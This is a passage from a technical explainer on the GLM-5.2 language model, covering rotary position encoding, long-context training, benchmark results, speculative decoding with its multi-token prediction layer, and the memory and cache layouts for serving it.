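Here |qᵢ| and |kᵢ| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φᵢ is the angle between them before the rotation. The result depends on the positions m and s only through the distance m − s. In the sentence about the old cabinet, "keys" is four places before "cabinet", so the rotation has the same effect whether the sentence opens the text or comes after 900,000 other tokens.

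The fastest pair rotates by 57 degrees per token and repeats about every six tokens. It distinguishes neighbouring tokens well but repeats too often to measure long distances, so the slower pairs measure those. The other 192 numbers in each query and key do not rotate, which lets a head also match tokens by content alone, at any distance.

### From a base of 1 million to 8 million

SemiAnalysis lists a base of 1,000,000 for GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 and 8,000,000 for GLM-5.2. The slowest pair, with i = 31, has the longest wavelength, meaning the number of tokens in a full turn:

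before: 2π × 1,000,000^(62/64) ≈ 4.1 million tokens

after: 2π × 8,000,000^(62/64) ≈ 30.6 million tokens

Both wavelengths are longer than the new window, so the slowest pair would not have repeated within a million tokens even with the old base. A more likely reason for the change is that it keeps the pair's angles within the range covered in training. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on texts of up to 202,752 tokens, over which the slowest pair turns by at most 18 degrees. Over 1,048,576 tokens, it would turn by 92 degrees with the old base, and the model would not have learned how to use the larger angles. With the new base, it turns by 12 degrees.

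The formula gives the following values for four of the 32 pairs:

| i | Tokens per turn, old base | Tokens per turn, new base | Turns in 202,752 tokens, old base | Turns in 1,048,576 tokens, old base | Turns in 1,048,576 tokens, new base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 32,269 | 166,886 | 166,886 |
| 16 | 6,283 | 17,772 | 32 | 167 | 59 |
| 25 | 306,000 | 1.55 million | 0.66 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
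| 31 | 4.1 million | 30.6 million | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

With the old base, the seven slowest pairs never completed a turn within 202,752 tokens. Over a million tokens, three of them would have completed one, and a very distant token could have had the same angle as a near one in those pairs. Increasing the base eightfold suits a window 5.2 times as long, because all seven pairs stay below a full turn and none turns more than 2 percent further across the new window than it did across the old one.

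The model also needs further training to adapt to the change. Every pair except the fastest now turns more slowly, so a given distance produces different angles from those the model learned. The indexer uses rotary encoding too, so the new base affects which tokens the model selects as well as how much attention they get.

### How Z.ai lengthened the training texts

After the main stage of training, with texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, Z.ai lengthened GLM-5's training texts in three stages of mid-training, according to *GLM-5*. The last column below gives the number of texts in each stage if every text had the full length:

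| Maximum length | Training tokens | Number of full-length texts |
|---|---|---|
| 32K | 1 trillion | 31 million |
| 128K | 500 billion | 3.8 million |
| 200K | 50 billion | 250,000 |

Training on long texts takes a lot of compute, especially since Z.ai added sparse attention only after these stages. With dense attention, a token in a text of 200,000 tokens needs on average 50 times as many comparisons as one in a text of 4,000. Training mostly on shorter texts reduces the compute needed, and the model then needs relatively little training at the greatest length.

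Much of the long training text came from software projects. Z.ai joined a code repository's files with records of changes, problem reports and proposed fixes, so that the model could learn how a problem described in one place relates to code in another. It collected about 10 million pairs of problem reports and proposed fixes, which came to about 160 billion tokens after filtering. Other long texts came from books, academic papers and general documents.

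Z.ai also constructed artificial long texts. In one method, it interleaved very similar texts to create connections across long distances. The aim was to counter the "lost in the middle" problem, in which a model overlooks information in the middle of its input. In the later stages, Z.ai increased the share of long documents and of synthetic agent trajectories (records of an agent's steps and their results).

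At the 200K stage, Z.ai added a small amount of training data resembling MRCR questions. GLM-5's scores on that test therefore partly reflect practice with similar questions, which makes them weaker evidence of how well the model handles other long texts.

According to Z.ai, the 200K stage also improved results on texts within 128K. Learning to handle longer distances may have made shorter ones easier, but the improvement may also have come from the additional 50 billion tokens of training. Z.ai gives no figures that separate the two effects.

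Z.ai has disclosed much less about GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that the company focused the training on coding agents, with tasks such as large implementations, automated research and complex debugging. Agent sessions can supply very long texts because every command adds its output to the context. Z.ai has not published how many tokens it used at the full length, whether there were intermediate stages between 200,000 and one million tokens, or how much of the material was synthetic. If it used 50 billion tokens, as in GLM-5's last stage, that would be only about 50,000 texts of a million tokens each.

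The focus on coding also makes it unclear how well the ability transfers to other kinds of text. For example, a model that has learned to follow a long programming session may be less reliable with a million tokens of legal documents.

### Finding facts and reasoning across documents

The available outside tests of retrieval with GLM-5.2 use only a small part of its window. Hurley (2026), in *GLM-5.2 vs. Opus 4.8 technical report*, gave three models source code from Python's standard library and asked for exact details, such as the class that a given class is based on. A program checked the answers. There were 100 questions at each of two lengths:

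| Model | 25,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 88% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 71% |

GLM-5.2 showed no decline, and Sonnet 5's drop suggests that the test can detect one. For some questions, Hurley renamed functions in the supplied code so that a model relying on its memory of Python would answer incorrectly. GLM-5.2's errors came mostly from confusing methods with the same or similar names in nearby classes, and they were not concentrated near the end of the text. But 50,000 tokens is less than 5 percent of the window, and Hurley used 100,000-token prompts only to measure how quickly the models responded.

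Artificial Analysis tests reasoning across several documents with AA-LCR. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on another model, describes the test as 100 difficult questions about material such as academic papers, company accounts and legal documents, which models must answer without tools. GLM-5.2 scored 71 percent, 9 points more than GLM-5.1. Each question comes with roughly 100,000 tokens of text, about a tenth of GLM-5.2's window. That also fits in GLM-5.1's 200,000-token window, so the larger window can't explain the gain. Artificial Analysis changed the test in September 2026, and later scores may not be comparable.

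No one appears to have published an independent test of how accurately GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 finds facts or reasons in texts longer than 200,000 tokens. *AttentionIndex* took measurements on GLM-5.3 at one million tokens, but they compare which tokens different indexers select, not whether the model answers correctly. *MWE-ECL* (2026), a study of how distant context affects a model's reading of a phrase, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash at up to one million tokens but GLM-5.1 only up to 128K.

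The closest test is by Kubicek and colleagues, who compared GLM-5.3-Flash's sparse attention with a faster replacement on RULER and on PaperTrail, their own test of finding and connecting facts across scientific papers. Accuracy was similar with both at 10 million tokens. This shows how well the replacement imitates the original, but it doesn't show that either one does well. The results also would not carry over directly to GLM-5.2, which scores each token separately, whereas GLM-5.3-Flash merges every four indexer keys into one before scoring them.

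Results for other companies' models vary. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested how well two models reason about networks of facts hidden in long texts, at three lengths. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71 percent at 200,000 tokens, 64 percent at 500,000 and 60 percent at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38 and 44 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. A model can evidently work at nearly a million tokens without its score collapsing, though a small test can easily miss a moderate decline.

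*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between recalling facts and using a whole text. It tested 30 models, none from Z.ai, on two other abilities. One was state tracking, or working out the result of a long series of changes. In one task, the model is given code files and a series of edits and must reproduce a few lines of the final version. The other was pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games.

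At 128K tokens, strong open-weight models scored above 90 percent on recall but often did no better than simple guessing strategies on these tasks. Some scores fell by up to 80 percent between 8K and 128K. Closed models tested at 512K were also nearly perfect at recall but much less reliable on these tasks.

The tests are somewhat harsher than the work GLM-5.2 is designed for. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, and they limited thinking models to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. A coding agent doesn't have to reconstruct a file from its history, because it can open the current version. It still has to keep track of its goals, its failed attempts and the user's instructions, which often aren't in any file.

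Users' reports do not fill the gap. In online discussions, one user found GLM-5.1 unusable beyond about 100,000 tokens, while another had found it stable up to about 200,000 at launch and suspected that a later decline came from Z.ai's hosting. For GLM-5.2, the news aggregator PulseAugur summarises a Reddit post that praises the model's coherence and recall of early parts of a conversation, but the summary gives no length. Such reports don't show how much of the performance is due to the model and how much to the host, which may store the weights at lower precision or shorten the context to save money.

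### Long programming tasks

Z.ai's best evidence for the million-token window is three tests that outside groups ran with the full window. The model card *GLM-5.2-FP8* lists the scores and settings for each test. Z.ai ran the other five tests below with smaller windows.

| Test | Run by | Window for GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Proximal | 1M | 30.5 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
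| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench | 1M | 20.1 | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 1M | 1.0 | 13.0 | 26.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Z.ai | 400K | 58.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| NL2Repo | Z.ai | 400K | 42.7 | 48.9 | 69.7 |
| DeepSWE | Z.ai | 400K | 18 | 46.2 | 58 |
| ProgramBench | Z.ai | 400K | 50.9 | 63.7 | 71.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Z.ai | 256K | 63.5 | 81.0 | 85.0 |

FrontierSWE consists of very difficult programming tasks, PostTrainBench tests how well an agent can improve a language model through further training, and SWE-Marathon requires hours of sustained programming. GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on the first two but scored only half as much as Opus on SWE-Marathon. It was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on all three.

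The FrontierSWE result is a "dominance" score, which appears to measure how a model does against the others in the comparison. GLM-5.2's score fell from 74.4 in June to 67.5 in August, although its weights had not changed. So although GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.8 in June, the two models may have solved different numbers of tasks.

Z.ai's model card doesn't report how many tokens the SWE-Marathon attempts used, so the agents may not have used the full million available to them. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached the limit of a 262,144-token window on fewer than 1 percent of programming tasks. Those tasks were short, however, and SWE-Marathon probably needs much more room.

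Z.ai's launch post describes one project that used 880,000 tokens, which would fill 84 percent of the window if they were all in context at once. This is the most direct sign that GLM-5.2 can keep working at such lengths, but it is a single example that the company chose to publish, without a comparison to a run with a smaller window.

GLM-5.2 also improved on tasks where the larger window could not have helped. It scored 20.9 on the physics problems of CritPt, compared with 4.6 for GLM-5.1. Z.ai limited each answer to 163,840 tokens, which would have fit in the old window. Better reasoning and programming would also raise scores on long tasks, so the increase from 1.0 to 13.0 on SWE-Marathon doesn't show how much the larger window contributed.

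### The same window with different post-training

GLM-5.3 shows how much scores on long tasks can rise without any change to the window. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai greatly expanded the post-training. The company told readers of its launch post, as quoted by Constellation Research, that it had moved the training tasks away from coding exercises and closer to "real units of expert work". The model page for *GLM-5.3* gives scores for both models:

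| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 run by | Difference in GLM-5.3's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 19.4 | 42.5 | Z.ai | New check for cheating on one task |
| FrontierSWE | 67.5 | 78.1 | Proximal | None stated |
| PostTrainBench | 31.7 | 39.8 | Z.ai | New check for use of outside models |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | Z.ai | Six hours per task instead of two |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 58.0 | Z.ai | Window of 1M instead of 400K |

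The SWE-Marathon score more than doubled, rising 23.1 points with the same base model and million-token window. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3's test itself. It replaced the cheating check on one task because, it says, the check could reject valid solutions, and it repaired the setup of two other tasks. These changes may have raised the score, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling. Proximal's result on FrontierSWE is better evidence that the improvement is real, because an outside group ran the test.

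Scores also depend on the version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored 13.0 on the original SWE-Marathon and 19.4 on version 1.1, so GLM-5.3's 42.5 can't be compared with the 26.0 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored in June.

On NL2Repo, where the model has to write a whole software project from a description, Z.ai changed the context window as well as the model, and raised the limit on each response from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens. The 9.1-point gain could come from the model, the window or the response limit.

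The larger window may still have been necessary for some of the gains. An agent that fills its window has to drop or summarise earlier work, and post-training can teach a model to use a long record only if the record fits. Measuring the window's own contribution would require running the same weights on the same tasks with different limits, such as 200,000, 400,000 and one million tokens, and recording how much of the window each attempt used. Z.ai has not published such a comparison for either model.

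## How the model drafts several tokens at once

Sharing token selections reduces the work in each pass through GLM-5.2, but ordinary decoding still needs a full pass for every token. Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one pass: a small, fast drafter predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together. GLM-5.2's drafter is its multi-token prediction (MTP) layer, which has about 10 billion parameters.

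### Drafting and checking

Suppose the main model has just produced "are" after "The keys to the old cabinet", and the MTP layer drafts four more tokens: "missing again and nobody". The main model then processes "are" and the four drafts in one pass. It can handle all five tokens in parallel, as in prefill. For each one, it computes what it would have put next:

| After | Draft | Main model's choice | Result |
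|---|---|---|---|
| are | missing | missing | Accepted |
| missing | again | again | Accepted |
| again | and | but | Replaced |
| and | nobody | | Discarded |

The software keeps "missing again but". It discards "nobody" because the MTP layer predicted that word to follow "and". The pass has produced three tokens. It would have produced one if the first draft had been wrong, and five if all the drafts had been right, because the main model also predicts the token after the last draft. The average number of tokens per pass is the accepted length. Serving software usually includes the main model's own token in the count, so the example has an accepted length of 3.

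The method saves time because the chip reads the weights only once per pass, however many tokens it checks. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that the method made Google's T5-XXL model two to three times as fast.

To draft a token, an MTP layer merges the main model's final vector for the text so far with a vector representing the latest token (vLLM, 2026). To draft the next one, the layer runs again, using the token it just guessed as the latest token and its own previous output in place of the main model's vector. One layer can therefore draft any number of tokens, but later drafts depend on earlier guesses and tend to be less accurate.

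### The acceptance rule

The table above assumes that the main model always chooses its most likely token. GLM-5.2 normally draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the check must preserve those probabilities. Let p(x) be the main model's probability for token x and q(x) the drafter's. Leviathan and colleagues' rule has three steps:

1. Draw a draft x from the drafter's probabilities.
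2. Accept it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it fails, draw a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

Suppose only three tokens can follow "missing again":

| | and | but | so | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Drafter, q | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The drafter proposes "and" 80 percent of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so "and" appears in 60 percent of cases, as it should. The software always accepts "but" and "so". When it rejects "and", it picks "but", the only token with p greater than q, which raises the share of "but" from 10 to the correct 30 percent. A poor drafter slows the model down but does not change the probabilities of its output.

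The overall chance of acceptance is

Σ q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

or 0.8 in the example. The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

d = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

For any two numbers, |p − q| = p + q − 2 min(p, q). The probabilities in each distribution add up to one, so

d = ½ (1 + 1 − 2 Σ min(p(x), q(x))) = 1 − Σ min(p(x), q(x)).

The chance of acceptance is therefore exactly 1 − d. In the example, d is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. Training the drafter to reduce this distance increases the share of drafts the main model accepts.

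### One set of weights for three steps

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead ordinarily takes a separate MTP layer for each step, with its own weights and cache. DeepSeek-V3 instead uses one layer, which is trained for one step and run twice during inference. On the second run, however, the layer receives its own output as input, which never happened in training, and the second drafted token is accepted less often.

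For GLM-5, Z.ai trained the draft layer over three steps that share the same weights. The layer learns to continue from its own output and takes up no more memory than DeepSeek's. With four draft steps on a private set of prompts, *GLM-5* reports an accepted length of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 8 percent advantage fits Z.ai's explanation, but the two main models also differ, and one may be easier to predict.

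### Sharing the selection and the cache

GLM-5.2 keeps the shared weights and makes three changes. Only the first draft step runs the MTP layer's indexer. Later steps reuse the indexer's selection, much as groups of layers do in the main model, and also reuse the first step's keys and values.

Training the later steps with the first step's keys and values removes another mismatch between training and use. In ordinary multi-step training, each step computes keys and values for the whole text from its own input vectors. In use, the MTP layer's cache for the accepted text contains only first-step entries, made from the main model's vectors, so later steps trained the ordinary way must attend to entries unlike those they learned from.

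Reusing the selection mainly reduces computation. Based on the configuration, one run of the indexer at the context limit takes about 9 billion FLOPs, and the rest of a draft step takes about 3 billion. LMSYS found that reuse made draft steps up to 1.9 times as fast with long texts, without harming the output. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), an account of a deployment by the company DaoCloud, calls this reuse a prerequisite for making MTP worthwhile on GLM-5.2.

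The serving software has to reproduce these details correctly. According to the same account, fixes to how vLLM set up the indexer and normalised vectors between draft steps raised GLM-5.2's accepted length from about 3 to about 4. A faulty implementation can therefore reduce accepted length by as much as a better-trained drafter increases it, and the only symptom is slower output.

### Rejection sampling

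The other two changes are rejection sampling, the acceptance rule described above, and a new training loss. Z.ai says in its launch post that both were inspired by work from Alibaba's Qwen team. That work, *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), compares rejection sampling with a simpler rule that serving software often uses. Under the simpler rule, the drafter always proposes its most likely token, and the software accepts it with the probability that the main model assigns to it.

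In the example, the simpler rule accepts "and" 60 percent of the time, while rejection sampling accepts 80 percent of drafts. Even a perfect drafter could not exceed 60 percent under the simpler rule, because the main model chooses "and" only that often. With rejection sampling, a perfect drafter would have every draft accepted. The difference matters most when the main model is uncertain, as it often is during reinforcement learning, where developers want varied attempts.

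A drawback of rejection sampling is that the software must keep the drafter's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every draft step. Li and colleagues note that the simpler rule can be faster overall when the drafter is weak.

### Training for the whole run

Developers usually train drafters with cross-entropy, which has the same effect as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the main model's probabilities. This is not the same as maximising acceptance, as two invented drafters show:

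| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Divergence | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| Drafter 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 80% |
| Drafter 2 | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 90% |

Drafter 1 has the lower cross-entropy because this loss heavily penalises drafter 2 for giving token C almost no probability. But the main model rarely generates C, and drafter 2 matches the main model better on the common tokens. A small drafter cannot match the main model everywhere, so the training loss determines where it makes errors.

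Li and colleagues' end-to-end loss also takes into account that one rejection ends the run. If αᵢ = 1 − dᵢ is the chance of accepting draft i once the earlier ones have passed, the loss for three drafts is

1 − ⅓ (α₁ + α₁α₂ + α₁α₂α₃).

The sum in brackets is the expected number of accepted drafts. With chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 2.12. Raising the first chance by 0.05 adds 0.12 to the sum, while raising the third by 0.05 adds only 0.04. The loss therefore gives more weight to early drafts without a developer choosing the weights.

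Li and colleagues compared the losses on a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters and three drafts per round. The table shows the percentage of drafts accepted under rejection sampling:

| Task | Cross-entropy | Distance at each step | End-to-end loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Code | 71.3 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| Software engineering | 75.1 | 78.4 | 83.1 |
| Agent tasks | 90.3 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
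| Conversation, absent from the training data | 65.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 |

The gains were largest on software engineering and agent tasks, which GLM-5.2 is meant for. Under the simpler acceptance rule, the choice of loss changed the results by less than 0.3 percent. That rule depends on which token the drafter ranks first, and the drafter learned mostly the same ranking from every loss. The new loss is therefore useful only with rejection sampling.

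### Z.ai's ablation

Z.ai tested the changes on coding prompts with seven draft steps, adding one change at a time. The last column is calculated from Leviathan and colleagues' formula for the accepted length, (1 − α⁸)/(1 − α). The calculation assumes that every drafted token has the same chance α of acceptance and that Z.ai includes the main model's own token in the accepted length.

| Version | Accepted length | Implied acceptance per draft |
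|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.56 | 83% |
| With shared selection and cache | 5.10 | 87% |
| With rejection sampling as well | 5.29 | 88% |
| With the end-to-end loss as well | 5.47 | 89% |

A gain of about six percentage points in the acceptance rate per draft makes the accepted run 20 percent longer, because a draft can be accepted only if the one before it was. Sharing accounts for 0.54 of the 0.91 tokens gained. But Raschka notes that the changes are cumulative, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each. For example, the new loss would probably have added almost nothing without rejection sampling.

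Z.ai measured the 5.47 figure using GLM-5.1's backbone and data, not the finished GLM-5.2. The figure is also not comparable with GLM-5's 2.76, which came from four steps on different prompts. The extra steps explain only a little of the gap. By the same formula, 2.76 implies an acceptance rate of about 70 percent, which would give 3.1 tokens with seven steps. Most of the rest probably comes from the prompts, since code contains many predictable stretches.

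### Why a longer run brings a smaller gain in speed

Decoding speed is the number of tokens per round divided by the time a round takes. If that time stayed the same, 20 percent more tokens per round would mean 20 percent faster decoding. But serving engines often use fewer than seven draft tokens, which limits how many can be accepted in a row. At the acceptance rates implied by the ablation, the accepted length would rise by 15 percent with five draft tokens and by 9 percent with three. Better drafts also do not shorten prefill, queueing or the time an agent's commands take to run.

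Increasing the number of drafts also lengthens each round. In vLLM's tests of Google's Gemma 4 with a separate drafter, going from 7 to 15 drafts raised the accepted length on school mathematics problems from 5.05 to 5.89, but the speed-up over ordinary decoding fell from 2.70 to 2.12 times. Most of the additional drafts failed, and the model still had to check them.

Checking is especially expensive in a mixture-of-experts model, because each draft can need different experts. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives a formula for the expected number of distinct experts if tokens choose at random. For n tokens in a GLM-5.2 layer, it is

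256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)ⁿ).

One token needs 8 experts, but the eight tokens in a round with seven drafts would need about 57. For a single user, the chip would then read about 180 billion parameters per round instead of 40 billion, which would cancel most of the benefit of producing 5.47 tokens. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring tokens often choose the same experts. With many users, other people's tokens already require most of the experts, so the drafts add few new reads. They still add arithmetic, which becomes the bottleneck when the chips process many requests together.

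### Measured speeds

In *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d*, Ayoub, Fama and colleagues ran the model on 32 NVIDIA H200 chips with and without MTP, using requests based on real programming sessions. The MTP layer drafted three tokens per round. The model accepted about 80 percent of the first tokens, 65 percent of the second and 52 percent of the third, for an accepted length of 2.95 tokens.

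| Simultaneous requests | Output without MTP | Output with MTP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,145 tokens/s | 2,159 tokens/s | 1.9 |
| 64 | 2,178 tokens/s | 3,788 tokens/s | 1.7 |
| 128 | 3,505 tokens/s | 5,647 tokens/s | 1.6 |

Each round produced nearly three tokens, but output less than doubled. The median time between tokens fell by slightly more than half, which implies that a round took about 1.4 times as long as an ordinary decoding step. The wait for the first token did not improve.

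Ayoub and colleagues also report that MTP let the same chips serve at least eight times as many requests at 30 tokens per second per user. This figure depends heavily on the threshold, because without MTP the system met it with 16 requests and just missed it with 32, at 28.7 tokens per second.

For a single user, LMSYS reached more than 500 tokens per second on eight NVIDIA B300 chips, with accepted lengths often above 5. vLLM's recipe page for GLM-5.2 reports lower accepted lengths of 4.00 and 3.62 on two AMD systems, with five draft tokens. It also warns that benchmarks with synthetic text tend to understate the speed, because the model accepts fewer draft tokens.

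Speculative decoding can make output slower when batches are large. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a much smaller dense model, on programming tasks. One drafter made decoding more than 2.5 times as fast with a single request, but above 32 simultaneous requests it was slower than without a drafter. SGLang's guide to GLM-5.2 likewise recommends five drafts for the fastest replies, one or two for moderate numbers of users, and none for maximum total output.

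The point at which drafting stops helping varies widely with the model and hardware. Ayoub and colleagues used 16 of their chips for decoding, so even 128 requests came to only eight per chip. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* covers much larger loads, though for the earlier models. On NVIDIA's GB300 system, with each user receiving 42 tokens per second, MTP raised output per chip by 81 percent while the system handled about 3,770 requests at once. At 63 tokens per second per user, output per chip was 18 times as high with MTP, because without it the system could reach that speed only with about a hundred requests. Neither comparison shows whether MTP would help an operator who wanted the most total output regardless of speed per user.

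### Other drafters

Developers can replace the MTP layer with a separately trained drafter. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.1 eagle3* describes one for GLM-5.1 that has a slightly lower accepted length than the MTP layer but produces more tokens per second in most tests, at batch sizes of both 1 and 32.

vLLM's recipe page for GLM-5.2 lists a newer type of drafter, DSpark. It makes its main predictions for a block of tokens in parallel and then adjusts each one to fit the token before it, so a longer draft takes little extra time. *DSpark* (2026) also uses total variation distance in training, alongside cross-entropy. The recipe reports more than 70 tokens per second for a single request on eight NVIDIA H20 chips with seven drafts, but gives no result for the MTP layer on the same machine.

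## What it takes to run the model

Tests of GLM-5.2 usually run on eight or more data-centre chips, mainly because no single chip has enough memory for the weights, let alone the KV cache.

### Weights and cache

At 16 bits per parameter, the 753 billion parameters take up 1,507 GB (billion bytes). Z.ai also publishes a version with 8 bits per parameter, which halves this to 753 GB. A case study on the programmers' site DEV Community lists the actual size of the 8-bit files as 703.74 GiB, or 756 GB.

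A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, at 141 GB each, has 1,128 GB of chip memory, enough for the 8-bit version but not the 16-bit one. Eight newer B200 chips have 1,440 GB, still slightly too little for the 16-bit version. SGLang's guide to GLM-5.1, which is the same size, therefore specifies eight H200 or B200 chips at 8 bits and sixteen at 16 bits. The older H100 has only 80 GB, so the guide doubles both numbers for it.

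Each token adds 576 numbers to the cache in each of 78 layers, plus 128 in each of 21 layers for the indexers. At the limit of 1,048,576 tokens, this gives

attention entries: 78 × 576 × 1,048,576 ≈ 47 billion numbers

indexer keys: 21 × 128 × 1,048,576 ≈ 2.8 billion numbers.

The attention entries therefore take up 94 GB at 16 bits or 47 GB at 8 bits. The indexer keys take up 2.8 GB at 8 bits, compared with 10.5 GB without index sharing.

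A measurement by the cloud company Vultr confirms the method. Vultr ran GLM-5, which has an indexer in every layer, on eight B200 chips. Each chip had 69.2 GB left for the cache, and the serving software reported room for 691,392 tokens, which works out to 100,155 bytes per token. The formula gives 78 × 1,152 + 78 × 132 = 100,152 bytes with 16-bit attention entries and 8-bit indexer keys that each carry a four-byte scaling factor.

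In its launch post, Z.ai says that GLM-5.2's design reduces computation more than cache size, which makes memory the bottleneck. Calculations support this. At the context limit, index sharing cuts computation per token 2.7-fold but shrinks an 8-bit cache only from 57.6 to 49.9 GB. On Vultr's server, sharing would have made room for about 748,000 tokens, which is 8 percent more than without it but well short of a million. Storing the attention entries at 8 bits would have made room for about 1.45 million.

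### Why eight chips can hold eight copies

A server with eight H200 chips has about 370 GB of memory left after loading the 8-bit weights. That should be enough for seven texts of a million tokens each, but in the simplest setup the server can't hold one text of that length.

That setup is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the chips, so each chip handles 8 of the 64 attention heads. In older models, each head has its own keys and values, so the cache is split along with the heads. In GLM-5.2, all heads read the same compressed vector, so every chip needs a full copy of the cache. Ayoub and colleagues found that each H200 had 27 GB for its copy. The eight copies took up 215 GB in total but held only 598,000 different tokens.

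The alternative is to give each chip its own requests and a full set of attention weights, and to spread only the experts over the chips. No two chips then store the same cache. Spreading the experts over sixteen chips instead of eight also leaves more memory on each for the cache:

| Layout on H200 chips | Tokens cached per eight chips | Tokens cached on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | 598,000 | 598,000 (the same on each) |
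| Separate requests, experts over 8 chips | 1.77 million | about 220,000 |
| Separate requests, experts over 16 chips | 5.2 million | about 650,000 |

The second layout holds three times as many tokens as the first, but each request has to fit on one chip, so the maximum text length is much shorter. An operator with one server therefore has to choose between serving many users and handling long texts.

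The published setups reflect these limits. NVIDIA offers the 8-bit version on H200 chips with up to 250,000 tokens of context, and a 4-bit version on four B200 chips with up to 500,000. vLLM's recipe page, *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, describes a setup that supports the full million tokens on eight B200 chips with an 8-bit cache. On eight AMD MI350X chips, it reports room for 2.2 million tokens in total, with each request limited to 524,288.

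The number of requests the system can handle at once falls quickly as prompts get longer. DaoCloud ran the 4-bit version on 24 NVIDIA B300 chips, with a target of at most 2.5 seconds to the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one. According to vLLM's published account, the system handled about 700 simultaneous requests with 8,000-token prompts, 300 with 16,000 and only 25 with 256,000. DaoCloud rejected the prefill layout with the highest output per chip because that layout's groups of two chips had too little room for long caches, and chose one that was about 8 percent less efficient.

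### LayerSplit

LayerSplit is Z.ai's method for avoiding duplicate caches. Z.ai's serving system for GLM-5.2 builds on it, according to SemiAnalysis. The method comes from an earlier Z.ai post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*. PulseAugur's *Lessons learned from debugging GLM-5 at scale for coding agents* links to the post, and traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates the Chinese version to 30 April.

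According to SOURCE // NEWS's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the method has each chip permanently store the cache for only some of the layers. When the model reaches a layer, the chip that stores that layer's cache sends a copy to the others, and they all compute the attention. The transfer runs while the indexer is selecting tokens, so it causes little delay. The indexer's keys have to arrive before the selection can start, but they are only about an eighth the size of the attention entries.

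With eight chips, each would store the cache for about ten of GLM-5.2's 78 layers. For a text of a million tokens, each chip would hold about 6 GB instead of 47 GB, plus about 0.6 GB of temporary space for the layer in use. The method suits prefill, where one transfer serves thousands of new tokens. In decode, the chips would have to send the whole cache again for every few tokens.

On GLM-5.1, LayerSplit raised throughput by 10 to 132 percent for requests of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, with the largest gains on the longest requests. The test had 90 percent of each prompt already in the cache. The gains may not be exactly the same on GLM-5.2, because most of its layers have no indexer and the transfer in those layers has to overlap with other work.

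Z.ai developed the method after users of its coding service reported garbled and repetitive output. Its engineers could reproduce the fault only under heavy load, in three to five of every 10,000 requests. One cause was that the software sometimes reused a piece of cache memory while another chip was still writing to it. Another was that the model sometimes read cache entries before they had finished loading. The errors came from the serving software and the weights were fine, so the faulty output was not a fair measure of the model's quality.

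vLLM's documentation for Huawei's Ascend chips describes a different division, by position in the text. Each chip keeps the attention entries for a share of the tokens, but every chip has all the indexer keys, because the indexer needs to search the whole text (vLLM calls this a replicated indexer). Index sharing is a real help here, since it reduces the part that every chip must store.

### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

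GLM-5.2 can keep most of its cache in the memory of the server's main processor, which is slower than the chips' memory but much cheaper. This works because the model reads only 2,048 tokens per layer for each new token. With dense attention, the chip would have to fetch the entire cache each time.

vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) uses this on GLM-5.3, which has the same base model. The software copies finished parts of the cache to main memory in advance. When the chips run out of room, it frees the space of the older parts. The indexer keys stay on the chips, so the model can still search the whole text. If it selects a token that is no longer on the chip, the software copies back only that token's entry, into a small buffer.

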